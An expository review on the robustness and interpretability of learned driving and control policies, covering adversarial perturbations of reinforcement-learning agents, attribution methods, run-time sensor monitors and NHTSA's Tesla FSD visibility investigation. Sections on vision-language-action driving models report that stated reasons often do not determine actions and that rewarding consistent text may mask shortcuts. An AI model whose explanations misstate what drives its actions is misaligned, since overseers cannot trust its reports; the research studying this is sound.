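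The formula depends on D, how far a sensor error can change the action, rather than on the size of the error itself. A large error is therefore harmless if the policy does the same thing anyway. Training can aim to reduce D, but a planner that never uses its cameras has a D of zero for every change to the images. The formula limits only how much worse the error makes the policy, which may already have been bad.

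The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest one-step reward. But the total reward always lies between −100 and +100 times that amount, so two totals can differ by at most 200 times it. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.01, meaning that no permitted error changes the probability of any action by more than one percentage point. Proofs of robustness for particular networks can be tighter.

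Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state when an adversary is present. In a small example with three states, the adversary makes one state look like another, and the policy that was best without the adversary gets no reward. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because its actions do not depend on the observation.

### Random noise against worst-case noise in control tasks

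Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on simulated walking robots. The policies received joint positions and speeds instead of images. Random errors and errors chosen by an attack had the same maximum size. The table shows the average reward for training with and without a penalty on D. The last column shows the worst result from five kinds of attack or noise.

| Robot | Training | Correct input | Random noise | Strongest attack |
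|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper (one leg) | With penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker (two legs) | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker (two legs) | With penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | With penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random noise reduced the ordinary walker's reward by 3 per cent, while the strongest attack reduced it by 80 per cent. The walker has only 17 inputs, and √17 is about 4, so the number of inputs can't explain a gap this wide. An attack can alter a moving robot's inputs at every step, and once the robot has fallen it earns no more reward.

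In the Atari game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered a policy's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. Testing with random noise alone would not have revealed this vulnerability.

### How errors grow over time

The sum from the start of this section also applies to successive actions. Suppose each of 100 steering decisions moves a car one centimetre too far to one side, and nothing corrects the error. The car typically ends up about 10 centimetres off if the side is random each time, but a metre off if it is always the same side. Normally the policy would steer back, but a steady error in the observed position can prevent it from detecting the drift.

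The compounding errors of imitation learning can grow faster still. Let ε be the probability of a mistake per step in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all t gives at most

ε · [ T + (T − 1) + … + 1 ] = ε · T(T + 1)/2,

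which grows with the square of T. The usual bound rounds this up to εT². If the policy has instead trained on the situations that its own actions lead to, as in DAgger, and makes mistakes there at the same rate ε, the expected number of mistakes is only εT.

At ten decisions a second, a 100-second drive has T = 1,000 steps. If ε = 0.0001, εT² is 100 and εT is 0.1, so the same rate of mistakes allows up to 100 bad steps per drive for the first policy and about one bad step in ten drives for the second. If noise raises ε tenfold, the first policy's limit rises to 1,000, which is every step of the drive, and the second's rises to 1.

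These figures are worst-case limits, and a car that steers back after a small error does much better than the first limit. The second also depends on mistakes being recoverable. Training a policy on situations its own actions lead to can teach it to get back into its lane, but one wrong action is enough to hit a pedestrian.

### Training on worst-case perturbations

Adding random noise during training hardly protects a network against worst-case perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network misread 89.4 per cent of digits perturbed this way when trained without noise, and 86.2 or 90.4 per cent when trained with it, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so training rarely includes a harmful one. Adversarial training uses worst-case perturbations instead and recomputes them as the network changes. This cut the error to 17.9 per cent and also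 slightly reduced mistakes on clean digits.

The method does not transfer easily to reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the Hopper in half of its training steps, its reward with correct input fell from 3,168 to 174. Wang and Liu (2025) suggest in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* that this may happen because a policy disabled by an attack gets no reward to learn from. They first train the policy to act in disturbed scenes much as it did in normal ones, then resume trial and error. In a cooking game with misplaced objects, this improved performance in both disturbed and undisturbed kitchens.

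Zhang and colleagues avoid the collapse differently, by training the policy on correct observations and adding a penalty that discourages it from changing its action when the observation changes slightly. In their Pong experiment, the penalised policy kept all 21 points under attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) returns to training under attack, but alternates between improving the policy and improving the adversary, which is also a learned policy.

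Fan and colleagues apply this idea to driving. They argue that earlier adversaries were poorly suited to driving because many looked only one step ahead, and others tried to reduce the car's total reward, which they could do by making the ride slow or uncomfortable. Fan and colleagues' adversary earns its reward only from collisions and can plan a series of small perturbations that together cause one. The driving policy trains against this adversary under two constraints. When its observations are correct, its actions must have a low risk of collision, as estimated by the adversary, and those actions must stay similar when the observations are perturbed.

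They report a success rate at least 27.9 per cent higher than earlier methods. However, their policy receives its own vehicle's speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and it controls only acceleration. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a network would perform if it had to find those vehicles in a camera image.

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained a second network to predict how many steps remain before the car hits something or leaves the road, and gave this prediction to the driving policy as an extra input. In simulations based on recorded Waymo and nuPlan traffic, this made policies more robust to random noise in simulated lidar readings without using any adversary.

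### What robustness costs on clean input

Keswani and Bhattacharyya got mixed results when the input was correct. On the Waymo scenes, the share of successful drives rose for four of the five training methods they tried, in one case from 67 to 92 per cent, and fell from 88 to 82 per cent for the fifth. On the nuPlan scenes, it rose for two and fell for three, and the largest drop was from 92 to 74 per cent. Anyone adopting the method would have to check it with their own training method and traffic.

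In theory, we should expect making a network more robust to reduce its performance on clean inputs somewhat, because if fragile features help to predict the right answer, a network that stops using them loses information. Ilyas and colleagues show this in a simple mathematical model, though they also describe a similar case in which a network can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised the reward of all three robots in the table on clean inputs, but computing the penalty a different way slightly lowered the walker's, from 4,620 to 4,486. In the Atari game BankHeist, the penalised policy scored slightly lower than the ordinary one on clean images (1,245 against 1,308) but much higher under attack (1,006 against 56).

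A less obvious drawback is that the policy may stop responding to differences that matter. Suppose an engineer wants a car to steer the same way whenever its reported position is within half a metre of the true one. Enforced strictly, this rule would make the car steer the same way everywhere, because any two positions can be connected by a series of half-metre steps. A penalty only discourages changes of action, so the car can still steer, but too strong a penalty will make it slow to correct a real drift. Choosing B(s) therefore means judging which differences are safe to ignore.

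*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) cites earlier findings of this kind, along with losses in clean accuracy and in performance in new situations. Korkmaz's own experiments show that robustly trained Atari policies are still highly sensitive to input changes in some directions. These directions differ from those of ordinary policies, and the sensitivity varies much more from moment to moment. This is hard to reconcile with her 2022 paper, which found that the two kinds of policy share sensitive directions. In both papers, though, robust training leaves some fragile features in place.

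### A drone with learned and classical controllers

A learned controller does not necessarily cope worse with noise than a conventional one. In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026) compared the two on a simulated drone that had to keep a target in the centre of its camera image and at a set distance. They trained two policies by reinforcement learning, one on the full task from the start and the other on gradually harder target positions. They also tuned two classical controllers, which compute each command from the target's offset and how fast that offset is changing, much as a PID controller does. One of these also regulated the distance to the target.

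All four received the same three numbers about the target (horizontal offset, vertical offset and distance) along with measurements of the drone's own motion. The researchers then added random noise to the three numbers. For the offsets, a typical error was a fifth of the image's width or height.

| Controller | Reward, clean | Change under visual noise (%) | Reward under noise (calculated) | Flights completed under noise (%) |
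|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, full task | 89.4 | −27.1 | 65.2 | 97.3 |
| Learned, gradual | 87.4 | −25.4 | 65.2 | 97.2 |
| Classical, offset only | 99.4 | −36.6 | 63.0 | 86.7 |
| Classical, with distance | 102.1 | −39.1 | 62.2 | 85.1 |

Noise cut the learned controllers' reward by a smaller percentage, but the classical controllers earned clearly more reward without noise. The fourth column applies each percentage loss to the noise-free reward that Jamwal and Chebrolu report for stationary targets, which puts all four controllers within about three points of one another under noise. The stronger evidence for the learned controllers is that they completed about 97 per cent of their flights under noise, while the classical ones failed in roughly one flight in seven.

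A learned controller is therefore not necessarily more sensitive to noise than a classical one, at least when it receives a few meaningful numbers. The study did not test the weakness described in this section, because the noise was random and was not added to the pixels. A simple colour filter found the target, and the simulator supplied the distance. A network that had to find the target in real images could be far more fragile, and an attack on even the controller's three inputs might do much more damage than the random noise did.

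The comparison may also be unfair to the classical controllers. They estimate the target's speed by subtracting one observation from the next and dividing by the short time between them. Even before the division, the subtraction makes independent noise in the two observations about 1.4 times as large. Engineers commonly smooth a noisy signal before doing this. Jamwal and Chebrolu tuned the classical controllers on clean input and left them unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how well these controllers would have done with smoothing.

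## Methods for finding out what a network relies on

An engineer can use a classical controller's formula to work out how it will respond to a change in its input. For a neural network that processes camera images, the engineer has to measure the response, either by calculating how sensitive the output is to each part of the image or by removing parts of the image and running the network again.

### One braking decision

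Suppose a car is braking at a red light behind another car. Let r be 1 if the signal is red and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the brake lights ahead are on. The network computes a score S and brakes when S is above 0.5. Its rule, which the engineer doesn't know, is

S = 0.1r + 0.8b

Both r and b are 1 in this scene, so S is 0.9.

Gradient attribution measures how fast S changes when one input changes slightly. Here it gives 0.1 for the signal and 0.8 for the brake lights. In a real network the inputs are pixels, and the backward calculation used in training gives the gradients for all of them at once. These values can be drawn over the picture as a heat map, also called a saliency map, which would be brightest on the brake lights.

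A removal test takes away one thing at a time. Removing the brake lights lowers S to 0.1 and the car doesn't brake, whereas removing the red signal leaves S at 0.8 and the car still brakes. Either method shows that the network relies on the brake lights as a shortcut, rather than on the red signal.

Now suppose the rule is S = min(1, r + b), so that either cue is enough. A slight change to r or b leaves S at 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing just one of the cues also leaves S at 1. An engineer using either method would conclude that the decision depends on neither. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input x̄ to the real input x:

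attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ ( x̄ + α(x − x̄) ) dα

The score rises from r = b = 0 until both inputs reach one half, then stays flat. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each cue gets 0.5. Removing both cues together would also work, but a scene with 50 objects has 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ possible sets to test.

### Heat maps of untrained networks

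If a heat map describes what a network has learned, erasing what the network learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. Maps made from plain gradients changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last image-processing layer.

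Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward calculation, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, a bird in the picture stayed recognisable in the map, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

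In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. A heat map that highlights a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about pedestrians, because some methods would outline the pedestrian even if it had not.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images and the task. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. So a method that fails the original test may still work on other tasks, but a developer would have to check it on a task where the right answer is known.

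### Explanations tested by changing the game

Even a heat map that depends on the network needs interpreting. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers based on heat maps of game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

Researchers usually make saliency maps by blurring, masking or recolouring pixels, which can produce pictures unlike any the agent met in training. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game itself, so that the picture still looked normal, to test three explanations of agents' behaviour.

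In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. But the map was poor evidence that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, because the highlighting depended on where the tunnel was. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right.

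In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's own character. Falsifying the score changed how much reward the agent earned, and some kinds of falsification made it play clearly worse, so the agent did rely on the score, much like the agents that used the scoreboard in Sonic. However, the heat map looked nearly the same whether the falsification did a lot of harm or very little. The tests also didn't support the remaining explanation, that enemies lit up when they came close. Measurements showed no consistent link between the enemies' brightness and their distance, and moving them closer barely changed the heat map. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

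### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

A study of CoinRun, the game with a coin at the end of each level, used attribution and then ran that kind of experiment. The researchers trained an agent for about two billion steps, traced its estimate of success back to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, and grouped that layer's activity into features. Many of these features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

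The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features usually helped explain why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted too far in mid-air and hit it. In another level, the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

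The researchers then edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to buzzsaws. If they had understood the feature correctly, the agent would hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to enemies hardly changed. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them, so the edited agent must have had another way of detecting them that the analysis had missed.

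The method also depended on varied training. Two researchers rated between 70 and 96 per cent of the features as interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, but only between 4 and 53 per cent in agents trained on 100. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, using features that responded to irrelevant background objects. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers say their explanation, that varied training produces interpretable features, is unproven. If it is right, networks trained on narrow data are both the most likely to have learned shortcuts and the hardest to interpret.

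### Comparing influence with physics

A car ought to rely heavily on some objects, so a large effect in a removal test isn't a fault in itself. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, compare each object's influence on a driving planner with a separate estimate of whether the object could physically affect the car. Their method needs no retraining, only access to the planner's internal description of each detected object. It deletes one description at a time, runs the planning part again and measures how far the planned path moves:

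rᵢ = ‖ path with all objects − path without object i ‖

Dividing by the largest rᵢ in the scene gives an influence Iᵢ between 0 and 1. The physics score is

ρᵢ = detection confidence · max(overlap with the car's path, urgency) · class weight

Urgency rises from 0 to 1 as the time to a collision gets shorter, and the class weight is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The method then calculates

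suspicion = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ)

and flags any object that scores above 0.5. If ρᵢ is 0.6 or more, it sets the suspicion to zero. A further term, for influence that varies with the weather or the type of road, played no part in the tests below.

Real recordings do not include a list of the planner's shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and wrote a simple planner with two shortcuts, braking for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine. The last column here shows the result of applying the formula to their average figures.

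| Object | Influence | Physics score | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 (protected) |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0 (protected) |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The mailbox can't be distinguished from the pedestrian by influence alone, or from the tree by physics alone. The billboard's average influence is low because the planner responded to it only in the sunny third of the scenes, where its influence must have been about three times that average.

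The researchers report F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of shortcuts found. CADET scored 0.92, compared with 0.50 for influence alone. Both methods found about nine in ten shortcuts, but 95 per cent of CADET's flags were correct, compared with 34 per cent for influence alone. Across four versions of the artificial planner, F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 and was lowest for the version that relied only weakly on its shortcuts. The benchmark suits the method because both shortcuts involve motionless objects, usually beside the road, which the physics score is designed to rule out.

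### CADET on a real planner

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing an object that could physically affect the car's path changed the planned path by 4.6 per cent on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5 per cent, a ratio of about 9.5. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by an average of 4.8 per cent, about as much as removing a typical relevant object.

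The researchers conclude that the planner sometimes relies on the wrong object. That may be true, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. Each frame had about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of several dozen values will usually be far above their average. It would be fairer to compare the wrong object's influence with that of the most influential genuine cause in the same frame.

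Dividing by the largest influence in the scene also creates false alarms. On an empty road lined with parked cars, the parked car with the largest influence gets a value of 1, even if removing it moves the path by only a centimetre. If its physics score is near zero, the method flags it. This probably happened in the audit, because by one of the paper's counts the 81 frames contain only 64 genuine causes, so at least 17 frames had none.

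The physics score comes from the planner's own perception, so perception errors carry over into the score. If the perception module misses a pedestrian, there is no description to delete. A low-confidence detection can also cause the method to flag a real hazard. For example, a lorry stopped in the car's lane, detected with a confidence of 0.3 and given a class weight of 1, has a physics score of 0.3, which is too low to protect it from being flagged. If the planner brakes hard for the lorry and its influence is 1, the suspicion is 0.7 and the method flags it. Guo and colleagues also propose deleting flagged objects while the car is driving, which in this case would remove the reason to brake.

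The rule also treats a police officer signalling from the kerb as irrelevant, because the officer is motionless and outside the car's path, although drivers rightly respond to such signals. The method keeps a car braking at a red light, because that car is in the path, so a planner that stops for the brake lights ahead instead of the signal would pass the audit. A planner that relies on its own speed reading would also pass, because the method removes only detected objects. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, because the method removes objects one at a time, it can miss a shortcut that depends slightly on each of many objects.

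### Plausible answers without a picture

Some driving models write down a reason before they act, for example that they are slowing for a pedestrian. This text may not show what the model relies on, because it may accompany the action without influencing it. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text. Developers use this design because writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

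The text may not depend on the picture either. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a test with 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They gave 12 vision-language models clean images, images corrupted in 15 different ways, and completely black images. Without a picture, GPT-4o kept about 95 per cent of its score on open-ended questions about what other road users would do and what the car should do. On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, it got 59.0 per cent right with the picture and 59.5 per cent without it, while guessing would get about 33 per cent right.

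A model can guess well without the picture because the question often names the camera and the object's position in the image, and because most traffic goes straight ahead. In the data set behind the test, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 per cent of questions about the car's own movement, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers. Some models did need the picture, such as Phi-3, whose score on the same multiple-choice questions fell from 54.5 to 17.5 per cent without it. These models are now old, and DriveBench tests their answers, not their steering. But it shows that a model can explain a driving scene fluently and sensibly without seeing an image of it.

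### Editing the stated reason

One can test whether a model's text influences its path by changing the text and leaving the pictures alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the model's reasoning, rewrote its decision (so that "nudge left" became "nudge right") or substituted a decision from another scene. Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The first three columns of figures show how much the path moved after this subtraction, as a percentage of how much it moved when the cameras were blanked. The last column gives the number of scenes in which, with the text unedited, the path ended on the side the model had named.

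| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Path on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 25.9 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 | too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path nearly always agreed with its text, yet reversing the text had much less effect than deleting it. This is probably because the scene and the route instruction determine both the text and the path, just as a pedestrian accounts for both the dashboard light and the driver's braking. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, a false reason shifted the path but removing the reason made no difference, so the model evidently could plan without the text. The direction it stated also predicted where its path ended no better than chance.

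That last measure is rough, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. The 19.5 per cent figure is small only compared with driving blind. It corresponds to an extra shift of about two metres at the end of the planned path, which could matter a great deal on a real road.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model's explanation had given as the reason. The new explanation never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the explanation depends on the image. But the new path did not always match the new explanation.

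Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which things in a scene were affecting the car. For example, a green light may be the reason it is moving, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may become a reason to stop, and a parked van may be irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy on the questions had little relation to the quality of the planned paths (its correlation with path error was only −0.1). This comparison is between models, so it can't show whether any one model acts on its own reasoning. In a direct test on a single scene, contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path. Manalu and colleagues found some effect, and their result deserves more weight because they used hundreds of scenes.

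### Training the text and the action to agree

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. An annotator compared 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The driving paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

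The researchers then trained a second model to check whether the scene, the stated reason and the action fit together, and rewarded the driving model for passing. This made its text 4 per cent more consistent than the best existing method of aligning text and action did, and 18 per cent more consistent than training on path error alone did. The driving model also responded 1.6 times as strongly to artificial changes in rare scenes, such as removing an obstacle from the lane.

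This is useful training, but Foutter and colleagues point out that consistent text does not prove that the model used it to choose the action. The model could select the action some other way and still generate a matching reason. Rewarding agreement may even make a shortcut harder to notice, if the model learns to produce the proper reason for an action that has a different cause.

### Features inside vision-language-action models

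Other researchers look inside VLAs, much as the CoinRun researchers looked inside their agent. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero

Suppose f₇ is large whenever the gripper is close to a cup. A researcher might label d₇ "near a cup", but so far the evidence is only a correlation. The researcher can test the label with steering, which means adding a multiple of d₇ to h while the robot is working and checking whether its movements change as expected.

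*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) summarises several studies from 2025. Khan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find steering directions in a model called Magma, and Molinari and colleagues looked for signs that a vision-language-action model (VLA) had learned to model its surroundings. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) also uses internal features to change what a robot does, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) continues this work.

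A known difficulty is that a feature may respond only to images or only to text. If a VLA had one feature for the sight of a cup and another for the word "cup", a researcher could switch off one and the robot would still reach for the cup. The CoinRun agent that could still avoid buzzsaws after the edit had a similar backup.

Sparse autoencoders have an advantage for finding shortcuts because they list features without anyone having to guess them beforehand. Someone still has to go through the list and recognise that a feature such as "left-hand camera" should not affect the choice of object.

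### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know. They trained classifiers on X-rays and pictures of dogs in which one class always came with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They kept the networks that had clearly learned the shortcut, meaning that they predicted that class more than 85 per cent of the time when the tag, stripes or blur was added to other pictures.

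If the user knew about the tag or the stripes and supplied pictures containing them, heat maps could confirm the shortcut, as could a method that measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user has defined. The blur was much harder to detect because it has no obvious shape to highlight. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in networks that didn't use it. On pictures without the tag, stripes or blur, the explanations did not reliably distinguish a faulty network from a sound one.

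The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Only the concept method helped those who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and finds that some explanation methods may reveal the difference even when the shortcut is unknown. This is a good way to compare explanation methods, but a developer with a single trained driving network has no version known to be free of shortcuts to compare it with.

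The methods in this section work best on shortcuts that people can name and remove, such as a speed reading, a scoreboard or a mailbox. They are much less likely to find a shortcut that has no clear boundary, is spread over many objects, or involves something the network should attend to anyway, like the car braking at the red light. A shortcut may also show up only in a scene that nobody has thought to test, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved or a bridge with no grass beside the road.

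## Detecting at run time that the sensors are failing

Heat maps and removal tests are for engineers who have time to study a recording. A car that enters a dust cloud has a second or two to react, so it needs a run-time monitor, a program that automatically detects when the car's input has become unreliable.

### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three approaches to runtime monitoring, using the example of a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. A monitor of operating conditions checks whether the vehicle is in the weather, light and places its designers intended. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. A monitor of the model's behaviour checks the network's activity or output for signs that its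 answer is wrong. All three are useful because a network may handle an unfamiliar picture correctly but fail on a familiar one.

The simplest checks need no neural network. Software can count the pixels stuck at the sensor's maximum, since a high count indicates glare, or measure the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which drops in fog. It can also look for a patch that never changes while the car is moving, which is probably mud. But the contrast check can mistake a snowfield for fog, and none of these checks can detect when the network misclassifies something in a sharp, well-lit picture.

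Disagreement between sensors is another warning sign. If radar reports an object 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, one of them is wrong. Developers can also train several networks from different random initial weights and compare their answers at run time. However, the networks can agree on a wrong answer, because those trained on the same data may have learned the same shortcuts, and those that share a camera lose the same information when the sun shines into it.

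To measure distance from the training data, a monitor can use features hᵢ of the image or of the network's internal activity. If μᵢ is a feature's average in training and σᵢ its typical spread, then

d² = Σᵢ ( (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ )²

The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, also corrects for features that vary together. Other monitors measure the distance to the most similar training examples.

### Where to set the alarm

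Suppose the only feature is contrast. In clear weather it averages 0.30 with a spread of 0.05, and in thick fog it averages 0.15 with the same spread. A typical foggy frame is then three spreads below the clear average. If both sets of values follow a bell curve and the monitor counts only low contrast as suspicious, the error rates are:

| Alarm when contrast is below the clear average by more than | False alarms, share of clear frames (%) | Missed fog, share of foggy frames (%) |
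|---|---|---|
| 1.5 spreads | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 spreads | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| 3 spreads | 0.13 | 50 |

The threshold is harder to choose because fog is rare. If 1,000 of every 100,000 frames are foggy, a threshold of 2 gives about 840 correct alarms and 2,250 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms are false. A threshold of 3 cuts the false alarms to about 130 but misses half the foggy frames. Averaging over several frames reduces both kinds of error, but a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres during each second of delay.

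*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests monitors on LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. When the best monitor rejected the most suspicious 20 per cent of frames, 32.86 per cent of the remaining ones were still failures. Rejecting 40 per cent lowered this to 23.47 per cent. Per 1,000 frames, missed failures fall from about 263 to 141, so the additional 200 alarms catch about 122 failures and reject about 78 good frames.

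That monitor used only the lanes LaneSegNet had drawn. It ranked a failed frame as more suspect than a good one 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A monitor trained on the network's internal activity scored 78.0 per cent. The best measure of distance from the training data scored 72.9 per cent, so unfamiliarity is evidently a sign of failure, but a fairly weak one.

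Advani and colleagues found a similar result with the planner VAD. They used 24 numbers (the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path) to predict when the path error would exceed two metres. Their predictions ranked a failure above a success 92.4 per cent of the time. Predictions from the planner's internal activity alone did so 86.8 per cent of the time, and adding that activity to the 24 numbers made no clear difference.

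Those 24 numbers may not reveal a blinded camera. Mud on a lens changes neither the speed reading nor the command, and VAD's planned path hardly changed when Li and colleagues blanked all its cameras. The monitor probably detects difficult manoeuvres, such as turns, rather than bad images.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Dario and colleagues note that networks are often too confident when they make mistakes. The usual confidence score explains a good deal of this. A network that chooses between "car" and "clear road" computes a raw score for each, z₁ and z₂, and converts them into

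confidence in "car" = exp(z₁) / ( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) )

Scores of 2 and 0 give the higher-scoring label a confidence of 88 per cent. The result depends only on the difference between the scores, and the two confidences must add up to 100 per cent. The classifier therefore divides its confidence between "car" and "clear road" even when the picture shows something else or only glare.

Training also raises the confidence. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can still reduce its measured error by making the scores larger. If the scores triple from 2 and 0 to 6 and 0, the confidence rises from 88 to 99.8 per cent, although the network has learned nothing new about cars. Unusual inputs can also raise the confidence. In a network that is linear region by region, the scores can become very large for an input far out in its region, so the confidence can be highest for the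 inputs least like the training examples.

Developers can correct a model's confidence scores so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. But they do this using recorded examples, and the correction may not hold in conditions the recordings don't include, such as a dust storm.

Object detectors also give confidence scores only to objects they have found. If fog completely hides a stopped lorry, the detector may output no box for it, so there is no low score to signal a problem and the planner's input shows an empty road.

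### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

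On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered 2,410,002 vehicles and examined whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which TTNews says could provide the basis for a recall. The opening document for this stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and focuses on whether the system detects its own degraded state and warns the driver in time.

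By then there were nine crashes, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, with missing or late alerts. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

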